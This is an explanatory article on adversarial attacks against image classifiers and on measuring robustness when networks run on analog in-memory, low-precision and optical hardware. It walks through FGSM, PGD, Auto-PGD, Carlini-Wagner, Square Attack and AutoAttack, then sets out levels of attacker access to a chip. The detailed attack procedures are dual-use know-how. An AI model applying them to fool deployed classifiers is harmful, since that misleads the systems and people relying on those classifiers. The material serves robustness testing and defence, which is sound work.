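# Adversarial attacks on neural networks and how to measure robustness on physical hardware

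## What adversarial examples are and what physical hardware changes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model produces a wrong output. In the textbook case, an attacker adds a faint, carefully chosen pattern to a photograph of a cat, and an image classifier labels it "truck" even though a person still sees a cat.

Researchers usually measure a network's robustness to such inputs on an exact digital copy of it. The deployed version may run on an analog memory array, a low-precision chip, or an optical processor, any of which computes a slightly different function from the digital copy. An attack built on the digital copy can then fail on the hardware only because the functions differ, and from the outside this is hard to distinguish from real robustness.

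The weakness was known before deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces it to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Biggio and colleagues found an effective general method of attack, which uses the model's own gradients to find a damaging change to the input. Szegedy's group also coined the term "adversarial examples". Some later attacks used physical objects, such as stickers on road signs or printed spectacle frames. Here, the physical object is the computer running the model, and the attacker still changes only the input.

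### The classifier, its loss and the attacker's budget

CIFAR-10 is a common test set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image is a list x of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels, three colours), scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A classifier uses its weights, θ, to turn x into ten scores, and the highest score decides the label.

The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the classifier gives the correct label y less support. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to y. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss. An attacker leaves θ fixed and adjusts x to raise the loss, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL. This gradient has one entry per input number, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases.

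The perturbation budget, ε, is the most an attacker may change any single input value: |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i. With ε = 8/255, each colour value may move by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, about 3% of the range.

Changes this small can do damage because there are so many of them. If every number moves by ε in the direction of its gradient entry's sign, the loss rises by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Suppose those entries average 0.02 (an invented figure). Each number then adds only about 0.0006 to the loss, but all 3,072 together add about 1.9. That increase lowers the probability of the correct class from 90% to about 13%. The estimate holds only close to the original image because the loss surface curves, so practical attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one.

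How an attacker gets the gradient depends on what they know about the system. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, and can compute the gradient directly. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs, which may be a full set of scores or just the top label. Black-box attacks are still practical, since recent methods typically need under 1,000 queries, according to NIST. An attacker can also train a substitute network, attack it, and try the resulting inputs on the real target. Evaluators study white-box attacks even where no real attacker would know so much, because they want to measure how the system performs in the worst case.

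Hardware complicates this division because an attacker can have every weight of the trained network and know nothing about the chip it runs on. Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) tested this attacker in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*. They called the attack white-box, although the gradients came from an exact digital computation that the target hardware did not perform.

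### How a crossbar multiplies

Most of the work in running a neural network is multiplying matrices of weights by vectors of inputs. A conventional processor spends much of its time and energy fetching those weights from memory. A crossbar avoids fetching them by multiplying inside the memory.

It is a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a memory cell at each crossing. Each cell holds a weight as a conductance, which measures how easily current passes through it. In phase-change memory (PCM), for example, a current pulse changes how much of a tiny volume of material is crystalline, which conducts well, and how much is amorphous, which conducts badly. To multiply, the chip applies the inputs as voltages along the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through each cell is voltage times conductance. By Kirchhoff's law, the currents that flow into a shared column wire add up. The current at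 the bottom of column j is therefore

I_j = Σᵢ Vᵢ G_ij

which is one entry of the matrix-vector product.

Take two rows and two columns. The row voltages are V₁ = 0.2 V and V₂ = 0.1 V. The cells in the first column have conductances of 10 and 20 microsiemens (µS), and those in the second column 5 and 15 µS. Then

I₁ = 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 4.0 µA
I₂ = 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 2.5 µA

All four multiplications and both additions happen at once, as would all the operations in a 512 by 512 grid. *Using the IBM Analog In-Memory Hardware Acceleration Kit for Neural Network Training* (Le Gallo, Lammie and colleagues, 2023) cites a projection of 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of an NVIDIA A100, a widely used AI processor.

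Conductance cannot be negative, so designers usually give each weight at least two cells and subtract one current from the other. A working chip also needs a digital-to-analog converter (DAC) to turn the input numbers into voltages and an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) to turn the column currents back into numbers for the next layer. Many designs instead hold the voltage constant and encode each input in the length of a pulse. The column then collects charge, and the arithmetic stays the same.

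### Where the device departs from the arithmetic

The calculation above describes the ideal model, which is the trained network run in ordinary floating-point arithmetic with no hardware errors. The device is the physical hardware that runs the network, and a nonideality is any way the device's computation differs from the ideal model's. The table shows the effect of five common nonidealities, applied separately and with invented sizes, on the first column of the example, where the correct result is 4.0 µA.

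| Nonideality | What happens | Result | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming error | The 20 µS cell settles at 18 µS when the chip writes the weight | 3.8 µA | Fixed until someone rewrites the cell |
| Wire resistance (IR drop) | The second row's cell receives 0.095 V, because current loses voltage along the wire | 3.9 µA | Fixed for a given input, different for another input |
| Converter rounding | The ADC can record only multiples of 0.6 µA | 4.2 µA | Fixed for a given input |
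| Read noise | The conductances flicker during the measurement | 4.05 µA, then 3.92 µA | Random, different on every run |
| Drift | Every cell has lost 10% of its conductance since programming | 3.6 µA | Slow change over hours and months |

The last column matters most for anyone attacking or testing a device. An attacker with access to the chip can in principle learn a fixed error and design the attack around it, but can only average over run-to-run noise because it changes each time. Drift makes earlier measurements of the chip slightly wrong. *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (Lammie, Büchel and colleagues, 2024) also separates fixed errors from run-to-run noise. It calls errors "non-recurrent" if they enter once, when the chip programs its weights, and "recurrent" if they enter anew at each multiplication.

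Other imperfections can be classified the same way. Cells stuck on or off and manufacturing differences between chips of the same design are fixed errors. Amplifier noise varies from run to run. Results also shift as temperature and supply voltage change. A digital circuit restores every signal to a clean 0 or 1, which removes small disturbances. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes this as a "safety net" that analog computing lacks.

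In *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing*, Luquin, Mackin and colleagues (2025) point out that the error from wire resistance is completely determined by the weights and inputs, so repeating an input with the same weights reproduces the same error. This error is easy to mistake for noise because it looks scattered when plotted over many inputs. The voltage a cell loses depends on the current flowing past it, which depends on every input and weight in the column. The paper also reports that training a network with random noise, which helps it tolerate read noise and converter rounding, prepared it much less well for wire resistance.

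The errors also interact. Suppose programming error has left the first column at 3.8 µA. The converter, which has levels at 3.6 and 4.2 µA, records 3.6. On the next run, read noise adds 0.12 µA, which pushes the current past the midpoint at 3.9, and the converter records 4.2. The recorded value has changed by 0.6 µA, five times the noise. If the noise had instead lowered the current by 0.12 µA, the converter would still have recorded 3.6. Rounding also affects attackers, because it makes the output a step function whose true gradient is zero almost everywhere.

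Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, built a simulator calibrated to measurements of PCM hardware. Its total error per multiplication was about 15% of the correct output, roughly the same as on a digital chip using 4-bit numbers. When they loaded an ordinary CIFAR-10 network into the simulator without retraining it, its error rate on unattacked images rose from 5.8% to 11.7% one hour after programming and to 15.2% after a year. Drift, which slows over time, explains the second rise. With an exponent near the low end of their fitted range, a cell loses about 23% of its conductance in the first hour and about half in the first year. The chip can rescale its outputs to correct for the average loss, but not for the differences between cells, which each drift at their own rate.

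The sources disagree about which nonideality matters most. Luquin and colleagues name wire resistance as the most significant circuit error, with about the same effect on a column's output as read noise. Rasch and colleagues found that networks suffered most from errors at the inputs and outputs of the crossbar, such as coarse converters and output noise. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) ranks programming error and converter noise above everything else. In the simulations for *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026), wire resistance was negligible. It produced an error of about 4% of the typical output in the worst layer, while one step of a 4-bit converter was about half of the typical output. Switching from 4-bit to 8-bit converters raised an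 unmodified image classifier's score from 4.0% to 44.4%. These studies assume different wires, converters and networks, so a ranking from one design is a poor guide to another, and anyone evaluating a particular chip has to characterise that chip.

### Low-precision digital and optical devices

A low-precision digital chip also departs from the ideal model, but more predictably. It stores weights and intermediate values in a few bits (a 4-bit weight has 16 possible levels) and can lose more accuracy when it adds up long sums. It has no read noise or drift, and its errors normally repeat exactly, both over time and across copies of the chip, although the rounding still disturbs gradients. Lammie and colleagues included such a chip, with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, among their comparison platforms and noted that an attacker can predict its errors.

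Optical processors are closer to crossbars. *In-memory computing on a photonic platform* describes a design in which phase-change cells on a light-carrying chip store the matrix, the energy of short light pulses encodes the input vector, and a detector reads the product. The weights are written once and the product is read on every run, so one would expect the same split between write errors and detector noise. The sizes of these errors will differ from those in an electronic crossbar, so a noise model fitted to a crossbar should not be used for an optical processor.

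### Three functions that share a set of weights

The ideal model computes f(x). The device computes something closer to F(x; e, t, n), where e stands for the fixed errors of this copy of the device, t for the time since programming, and n for the noise of this run. There is usually a third function, the simulator, which replaces e, t and n with its designers' best approximations. All three start from the same trained weights, and people tend to call each of them "the network".

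A good simulator can come very close to a chip's ordinary accuracy. Lammie and colleagues report that their CIFAR-10 network scored 84.85% on the simulator and 84.31% on the PCM chip, against about 88.4% in floating point. But an attack depends on how a function behaves around individual images, which can differ even when average accuracy matches. At those scores, the simulator and the chip could in principle differ on whether they classify an image correctly for up to 31% of the test set. They surely agree much more than that, but the two accuracies alone are not enough to show it.

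Simulators also simplify in ways that matter more to an attacker than to an ordinary user. Rasch and colleagues treat every noise source as Gaussian, leave out some fixed crossbar effects, and warn that their model does not replace detailed circuit simulation. Lammie and colleagues, who judged wire resistance to be small on their chip, include it in their simulator's random output noise. On the chip, wire resistance causes the same error each time an input is repeated, but in the simulator the error changes with each draw. An attacker who averages over many simulated runs would therefore remove an error that remains on the real device.

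An attack computed on an ideal model can make a vulnerable device look robust. In a one-dimensional example, the input is 0.45 and the budget is 0.10. The ideal model changes its label above 0.50, but the device changes its label above 0.53 because of its fixed errors. An attack on the ideal model stops at 0.51, as soon as it succeeds. The device still gives the right label at 0.51, so a tester might record it as robust, even though it fails at 0.54, which is within the budget.

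So a figure such as robust accuracy, the share of all test inputs still classified correctly under attack, should be reported with both the function the attacker used to build the inputs and the function that classified them. Roy and colleagues built their attacks on either the exact model or a simulated crossbar, and classified the inputs with a simulated crossbar rather than a fabricated chip. For their main results on the PCM chip, Lammie and colleagues built the attacks on the simulator and ran them on the chip. They separately tested attacks built on the chip itself. Papers are often less clear than these. In *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems*, a survey of security in brain-inspired hardware, Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues (2026) observe that device studies often report noise or robustness without defining what the attacker knows, can access or wants to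 achieve.

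## Generating adversarial examples on an ideal model

On the ideal model, an attacker can compute the exact gradient of the loss with respect to every input value using backpropagation, the method also used to adjust the weights during training. This takes only a few times as much computation as classifying the image. Attacks differ mainly in how they use the gradient. Attacks on physical devices reuse the same algorithms, so tests of those devices also have the weaknesses of those algorithms.

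### The fast gradient sign method

The cheapest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived it by treating the loss as a linear function of the input close to the original image. Write g for the gradient ∇ₓL(θ, x, y) and δ for the change to the image. For small changes,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

The attacker has no influence on the first term. In the sum, each δᵢ appears once and has its own limit, −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε, so the attacker can choose each one separately. Where gᵢ is positive the best choice is +ε, and where it is negative the best choice is −ε. The attacked image is therefore

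x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so an input value with barely any influence moves as far as the most influential one. Moving the less influential values doesn't reduce how far the others can move, because the budget limits each value separately.

A classifier with four inputs is small enough to work through by hand. It has two classes, computes the score w·x + b, and chooses the first class if the score is positive. For an input that belongs to the first class, the score is also the margin, meaning the amount the score can fall before the label changes. Let the weights be w = (0.5, −1.0, 0.25, 0.75), the constant b = 0.20, and the input x = (0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.2). Then

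margin = 0.5 × 0.4 − 1.0 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.20 = 0.20

To raise the loss, the attacker has to lower the margin. That means lowering the first, third and fourth inputs, which have positive weights, and raising the second. Each input contributes ε times the absolute value of its weight, so the margin falls by

ε × (0.5 + 1.0 + 0.25 + 0.75) = 2.5ε

The label flips when 2.5ε exceeds 0.20, or equivalently when ε exceeds 0.08. With ε = 0.06, the margin is still 0.05. With ε = 0.10, the attacked input is (0.3, 0.6, 0.5, 0.1) and the margin is −0.05, so the classifier gets it wrong.

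Random changes of the same size do much less. There are 16 ways to move all four inputs up or down by 0.10, and only this one makes the margin negative. Goodfellow and colleagues note that noise in general has, on average, no effect along any particular direction. When they trained a network on images with random changes of ±ε, its error rate on FGSM examples was 86.2%, compared with 89.4% when they trained without the noise.

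For a linear classifier, no change within the budget lowers the margin more than FGSM does, so the four-input classifier is robust on this input for any ε below 0.08. A neural network is only roughly linear, and only near the original image, so an attack may miss an adversarial example, and its failure doesn't prove that the network is robust.

The approximation still produces effective attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it with ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. A linear classifier that separated 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate on the original images misclassified 99% of the attacked images. The neural network that misclassified 89.4% of attacked images had an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

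FGSM uses its whole budget in one step, based on the gradient at the starting point. If the loss surface curves along the way, the step can end at a harmless input. A network trained on FGSM examples can learn to exploit this weakness, so a low error rate on such examples may not show that it resists other attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues' network had an error rate that fell to 17.9% on new FGSM examples after this kind of training. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) later found that, with large budgets, their FGSM-trained networks overfitted to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and had no robustness against a multi-step attack.

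### Projected gradient descent

That attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. (The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" refers to the negative of the loss.) It works as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point x⁰ within the budget by adding to each input value a random number between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, xᵗ.
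3. Move every input value by a step of size α in the direction of its gradient entry's sign.
4. Project the result back into the allowed region. If a value has moved more than ε from the original, return it to the limit, and cut off anything below 0 or above 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, and stop if the classifier mislabels the point.
6. If the classifier gets every point right, start again from another random point. Count the image as robust only when all the runs have failed.

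In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π[xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))]

where Π is the projection. Suppose a pixel value was originally 0.50, the budget is 0.03, and the value now stands at 0.52. A step of 0.02 would take it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53.

The step size α has to suit the budget ε. T steps can change an input value by at most αT, which should exceed ε so that the attack can reach the limit and still change direction. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, where ε was 0.3. On CIFAR-10 they used steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255, taking seven steps in training and 20 in their hardest test. Steps that are too long make the attack overshoot the maxima of the loss.

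Extra PGD steps and restarts find more adversarial examples, with diminishing returns. Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples, in this case generated by PGD. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unattacked images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Their MNIST network classified 93.2% correctly against one run of 40 steps, 91.8% against one run of 100 steps, and 89.3% against 20 runs of 100 steps each.

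Restarts help because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget, and a single run climbs only one of them. For a handful of images, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points each. The peaks they found were far apart but very similar in height, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

That has held up fairly well for their own network, but not for many others. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy as the loss.

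### Automatic step size

Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps with each of seven fixed step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε. In most cases the loss stopped rising after a few steps, at a level that depended on the step size. Running an attack for many steps is therefore poor evidence that it is strong.

Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε, which is long enough to cross the whole allowed range. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss, or if it did not halve the step size at the previous checkpoint and has found no higher loss since. After halving, it returns to the best point so far and searches more finely around it. Each move also carries over a quarter of the previous one, which keeps the long early steps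 from changing direction abruptly.

Auto-PGD's user chooses only the number of steps. Croce and Hein compared it with six fixed-step-size versions of PGD on 43 defended networks. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks with the cross-entropy loss and on 35 with the loss they designed to replace it.

### Choice of loss

The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. Its gradient shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1, so an attacker gets the least guidance on the images the classifier is most confident about.

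Suppose a classifier gives three classes the scores 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. The probability of the correct class is about 87%. Multiplying all the scores by 10 leaves the label of every image unchanged, so the classifier is exactly as robust as before. But the probability of the correct class rises to 1 minus about two billionths, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1, and the gradient nearly vanishes. A sign step changes each pixel by the same amount however small its gradient entry is, unless the entry is exactly zero, in which case the pixel doesn't change.

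Croce and Hein saw this happen in a published defence by Atzmon and colleagues. Almost every gradient entry was zero, and PGD had almost no effect. Dividing the scores by a constant changed no labels but made the same attack far more effective.

Their alternative is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), named after the logits, which are the raw scores before the classifier turns them into probabilities. For a correctly classified image with correct score z_y and next-highest scores z₂ and z₃, it is

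DLR = −(z_y − z₂) / (z_y − z₃)

Scores of 5, 3 and 1 give a loss of −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Scores of 50, 30 and 10 give the same loss because the scale cancels. The loss is positive only when the classifier mislabels the image.

An attacker can also aim at a particular wrong class. Croce and Hein ran the DLR attack once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes and counted it as successful if any run succeeded. On colour photographs, this beat the untargeted version for 35 of 36 networks, in one case by more than 12 percentage points.

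### The Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD fixes the budget and looks for the highest loss within it. Other attacks fix the outcome, a wrong label, and look for the smallest change that produces it. The best known of these comes from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Its main version measures the change by its ordinary Euclidean length, which papers call the L2 norm. (A limit on the largest change to any single value, like ε, is an L∞ limit.)

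The attack chooses a target class t and minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′)

where f(x′) = max(highest score among the other classes − score of t, −κ)

The first part keeps the change small, and the second pushes the score of class t above the rest. With κ = 0, f is positive until class t has the highest score, and zero after that. Then only the first part acts, and it pulls the image back towards the original until the image is just past the decision boundary. A larger κ makes the attack continue until class t leads by κ.

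If the constant c is too small, the attack never changes the label, and if it is too large, the attack changes the label but ends up far from the original. Carlini and Wagner therefore searched for the smallest c that works, running up to 10,000 steps of a standard optimiser at each of 20 trial values. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1 without projection, they wrote each one as ½(tanh(u) + 1) and let the optimiser adjust u, which can take any value.

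In the four-weight example, the shortest change that reaches the boundary is (−0.053, +0.107, −0.027, −0.080), with a length of 0.146. It is proportional to the weights, so the second input moves most. Under the L∞ limit, all four inputs move by 0.08, for a length of 0.16. The L2 solution is shorter, but it would exceed a per-value limit of 0.08 because the second input moves by 0.107. A result for one kind of budget is therefore weak evidence about the other.

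Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f. On MNIST, with random target classes, the score difference above needed an average change of length 3.47, while cross-entropy needed 4.35. They then tested the attack against defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attack succeeded on every image.

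Examples made with the smallest possible change are fragile. Carlini and Wagner had to check that theirs still worked after rounding to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file, and repaired some by adjusting single pixels. On a device, small errors shift the decision boundary, so an example with κ = 0 can easily be classified correctly again. The method is also slow, requiring up to 200,000 gradient computations per image. In some papers, "CW" refers only to the score-difference loss used inside ordinary PGD. Mądry and colleagues used this version, and their CIFAR-10 network kept 46.8% accuracy after 30 steps, one percentage point more than after 20 steps with cross-entropy.

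### Attacks that need no gradient from the target

Square Attack needs only the classifier's scores. It starts by shifting the image by +ε or −ε in vertical stripes. It then picks a random square patch, sets the change in each colour channel across that patch to +ε or −ε, and submits the result to the classifier. If the correct class's score has fallen relative to the other classes' scores, it keeps the new patch; otherwise it discards it. It repeats this step with squares that get smaller as the attack proceeds.

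Guesswork can succeed even with 3,072 input values because the attack keeps each change that helps. In the four-weight example, guessing all four signs at once takes 16 tries on average to find the worst combination, while flipping one sign at a time and keeping each flip that lowers the margin takes at most four. A neural network is less orderly because the effect of one patch depends on the others, but the same principle applies.

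The attack requires many queries. Croce and Hein allow 5,000 per image, or up to 50 million classifications for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10.

Methods such as SPSA instead estimate a gradient by nudging the input and measuring how the scores change. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared the approaches on small artificial networks for which the best possible change was known. On the largest network, PGD scored 0.97, SPSA 0.79 and Square Attack 0.55, where 1 means the ideal direction. Gradient-free attacks waste some of their budget, but they still find a useful direction.

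The one-pixel attack limits the number of changed pixels (the L0 distance) and lets the chosen pixel take any colour. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and each could take about 17 million colours. That makes some 17 billion candidates, too many to try one by one, so the attack searches with differential evolution. It keeps a population of candidates, each consisting of a position and a colour, combines them to make new ones, and replaces a candidate when the new one lowers the probability of the correct class more.

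In the four-weight example, only the second input can flip the label alone, by rising from 0.5 to just above 0.7. The fourth input would have to fall by more than 0.27, but it starts at 0.2 and cannot go below zero. A one-pixel attack usually far exceeds a budget such as 8/255, so its successes do not count towards robust accuracy at that budget. Its failures are weak evidence of robustness, since a classifier can withstand every single-pixel change and still misclassify the image when all the pixels change slightly.

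In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on a substitute network and hardly uses the target. This works because different networks often make the same mistakes, but its success depends heavily on how similar the networks are. Mądry and colleagues measured this with seven-step PGD on their CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy was 50.0% when they attacked it directly. Its accuracy was 64.2% on examples from an independently trained copy and 86.0% on examples from a copy trained only on ordinary images, close to its 87.3% without an attack. Carlini and Wagner found that a larger κ makes examples transfer better, since an example well past one network's boundary is more likely to be past another's too.

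An attack computed on the ideal model and then tried on a physical device is also a transfer attack, with the ideal model as the substitute. It is an unusually good substitute because it shares the device's trained weights.

### AutoAttack, and why an evaluation needs a gradient-free attack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack, with every setting fixed in advance. It contains Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, targeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, Square Attack, and the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which uses gradients to look for the smallest change to the image that makes the model misclassify it. The gradient attacks run for 100 steps per target. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

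They tested 49 networks from published defences, excluding those with random outputs. For all but one, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had claimed, and for 13 the gap was more than 10 percentage points. The table gives the percentage of images that five of the CIFAR-10 networks still classified correctly, with ε at or very near 8/255. Each row names the group that proposed the defence.

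| Defence | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Original claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| Chan and colleagues | 93.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 | 15.5 |
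| Xiao and colleagues | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

The gradient attacks give nearly the same robust accuracy on the adversarially trained network in the first row. On the network from Pang and colleagues, a tester who ran only the cross-entropy attack would have reported 89.5% robust accuracy when the true figure was zero.

The last row is the best argument for including a gradient-free attack. FAB had no effect on this network, and Square Attack reduced its accuracy more than any of the gradient attacks did. An attacker who has the gradient also has the scores, so the gradient attacks should have done at least as well as Square Attack. They must have missed adversarial examples because of gradient masking, in which the gradients mislead the attacker. Without Square Attack, the evaluation could have put the network's robust accuracy as high as 32.3%, instead of 18.5%.

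Transfer attacks can expose the same problem. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked their FGSM-trained network directly, its error rate was 17.9%. When they used adversarial examples generated on the original, undefended network, it was 19.6%. The difference is small, but a direct attack that works properly should cause at least as many errors as a transferred one.

A gradient-free attack cannot replace gradient-based ones. On the network from Chan and colleagues, Square Attack left accuracy at 71.4%, while Auto-PGD brought it close to zero. Of the three gradient-free options, Square Attack is the most useful for a standard evaluation because it stays within the per-value budget, unlike the one-pixel attack, and queries the target directly, so it doesn't depend on finding a good substitute model.

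### The minimum in 2026

AutoAttack is still the accepted baseline. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) both describe it as the standard. *RobustBench* (2020), the main public leaderboard for defended image classifiers, uses it to score models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at ε = 8/255 classified 75.28% of test images correctly under AutoAttack and 93.6% without an attack. The average accuracy under attack at that budget was 53.44%. None of the 186 models dates from after 2024, so the leaderboard may be behind current research.

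FGSM alone, or a short run of PGD with a fixed step size, no longer counts as an adequate test. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks. It gave each attack 2,000 passes through the network per image and scored it by how close it came, across all perturbation budgets, to the smallest changes that any of the attacks had found. For L∞ changes on CIFAR-10, the two versions of Auto-PGD led with 97.6% and 97.5%, while FGSM scored 62.9%. No attack that ranked first in any category used a fixed step size.

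An attack's score also depends on its software implementation. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Auto-PGD scored 97.0% in one library and 39.1% in its original code. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the library used the DLR loss by default, while the original code used cross-entropy. Another library restarted Auto-PGD five times instead of once, so the attack ran out of allowed passes before trying smaller budgets. A follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), warns against using off-the-shelf attack code without validating it, so a tester should first confirm that an implementation reproduces a known result.

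Researchers often shorten AutoAttack to save computing time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops FAB as ineffective against its models, cuts the steps from 100 to 40 and keeps Square Attack. The paper acknowledges that some borderline images survive this shorter run but would not survive a full one. Omitting FAB is easy to defend because it rarely lowers the combined result by much in Croce and Hein's table, but omitting Square Attack would remove the only protection against misleading gradients.

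Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. RobustBench therefore lists the lowest accuracy to which anyone has reduced each defence alongside the AutoAttack score, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). *Adversarial Frontiers* also objects to testing at a single ε, because a single result cannot show whether the network is robust or the attack failed. It favours combining minimum-change attacks to measure accuracy at many values of ε.

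Good practice also includes an adaptive attack, which a tester designs for the particular defence. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) repeats a 2019 checklist that includes adaptive attacks, a varied set of attacks, and a check that each one has converged. Designing an adaptive attack takes skill, and *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures how well language models can do it. A model receives a published defence and has to produce 1,000 altered images that defeat it. Returning the images unchanged leaves accuracy at 85.8%, the baseline an attack has to lower.

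AutoAttack always needs some adaptation for a physical device, because three of its four attacks need gradients and a chip returns only outputs. The fourth, Square Attack, can run on the chip directly, but if the outputs vary from run to run, it can keep a change that only seemed to help because of that variation. When Croce and Hein tested classifiers with random outputs, they averaged over 20 runs before accepting a change. They left out FAB because its examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a small variation can make them fail.

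## Defining the attacker and modelling the device

How far an attacker can adapt these methods to a chip depends on what they can find out about it, so anyone reporting a robustness result for a device has to state what the attacker could see.

### Five levels of access

The table runs from the least contact with the target chip to the most.

| The attacker has | What this tells them about the device | What a robustness result at this level covers |
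|---|---|---|
| The ideal weights only | Nothing | Attackers who copied the model and ignore the hardware |
| A simulator of the hardware type | The usual size and pattern of its errors | Attackers who know the design, if the simulator is accurate |
| Another chip of the same type | Real errors, but partly the other chip's own | Attackers who buy the product to prepare an attack on someone else's |
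| Queries to the target chip | The combined effect of all its errors on the output | Users of the device, up to a stated number of queries |
| Measurements inside the target chip | The signals in each layer, and so an estimate of the stored weights | Attackers with laboratory access, which is close to the worst case |

An attacker at one level of the table may not have everything listed above it. A customer who can query a device may never see its weights. In one scenario that Roy and colleagues tested, the attacker reads the crossbar hardware's output scores but does not have the weights. A test report should list what the attacker has and state whether the device returns scores or only a label.

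An attacker who has only the ideal weights is limited to a software-crafted attack (papers call this a non-adaptive attack), which they compute on the ideal model and then try on the device. This takes no more work than attacking any other digital network. Anyone can do it if the weights are public; otherwise, the attacker has to steal them first. Some designers scramble the weights stored in a crossbar to prevent theft, but Sorrentino and colleagues describe an attack that defeated 90% of 176 such protection schemes within 1,000 seconds.

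The other four levels allow a hardware-aware attack (called adaptive in the literature), which uses knowledge of the device. The easiest way to get that knowledge is from a simulator. The chip's designers will already have one, and outsiders can start from open-source toolkits such as IBM's, although a manufacturer may not disclose enough about its technology for them to set the parameters correctly. Simulation is also slow. When Roy and colleagues ran Square Attack, they allowed up to 1,000 queries per image on the exact digital network but only 30 on the simulated crossbar, so any comparison between the two has to allow for that difference.

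An attack built on an inaccurate simulator of the device can also be weaker than one built without a simulator. In one test, an attack built on the wrong crossbar model did less damage than an attack built on the ideal network. A tester should therefore also run the attack built on the ideal network, and count an image as robust only if both attacks fail on it.

An attacker who buys a second chip no longer has to guess about wires, converters and noise. Any customer can buy a mass-produced device, but a research prototype may be available only to its makers and their partners. The second chip has its own programming errors, so an attack that depends on them may fail on the target. Lammie and colleagues argue that inputs crafted for one analog chip are specific to it and therefore of little use against many copies. They measured only one chip, so this is still a prediction. An attacker could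 also buy several chips and look for inputs that fool all of them, and a robustness claim about a whole product line should cover that case.

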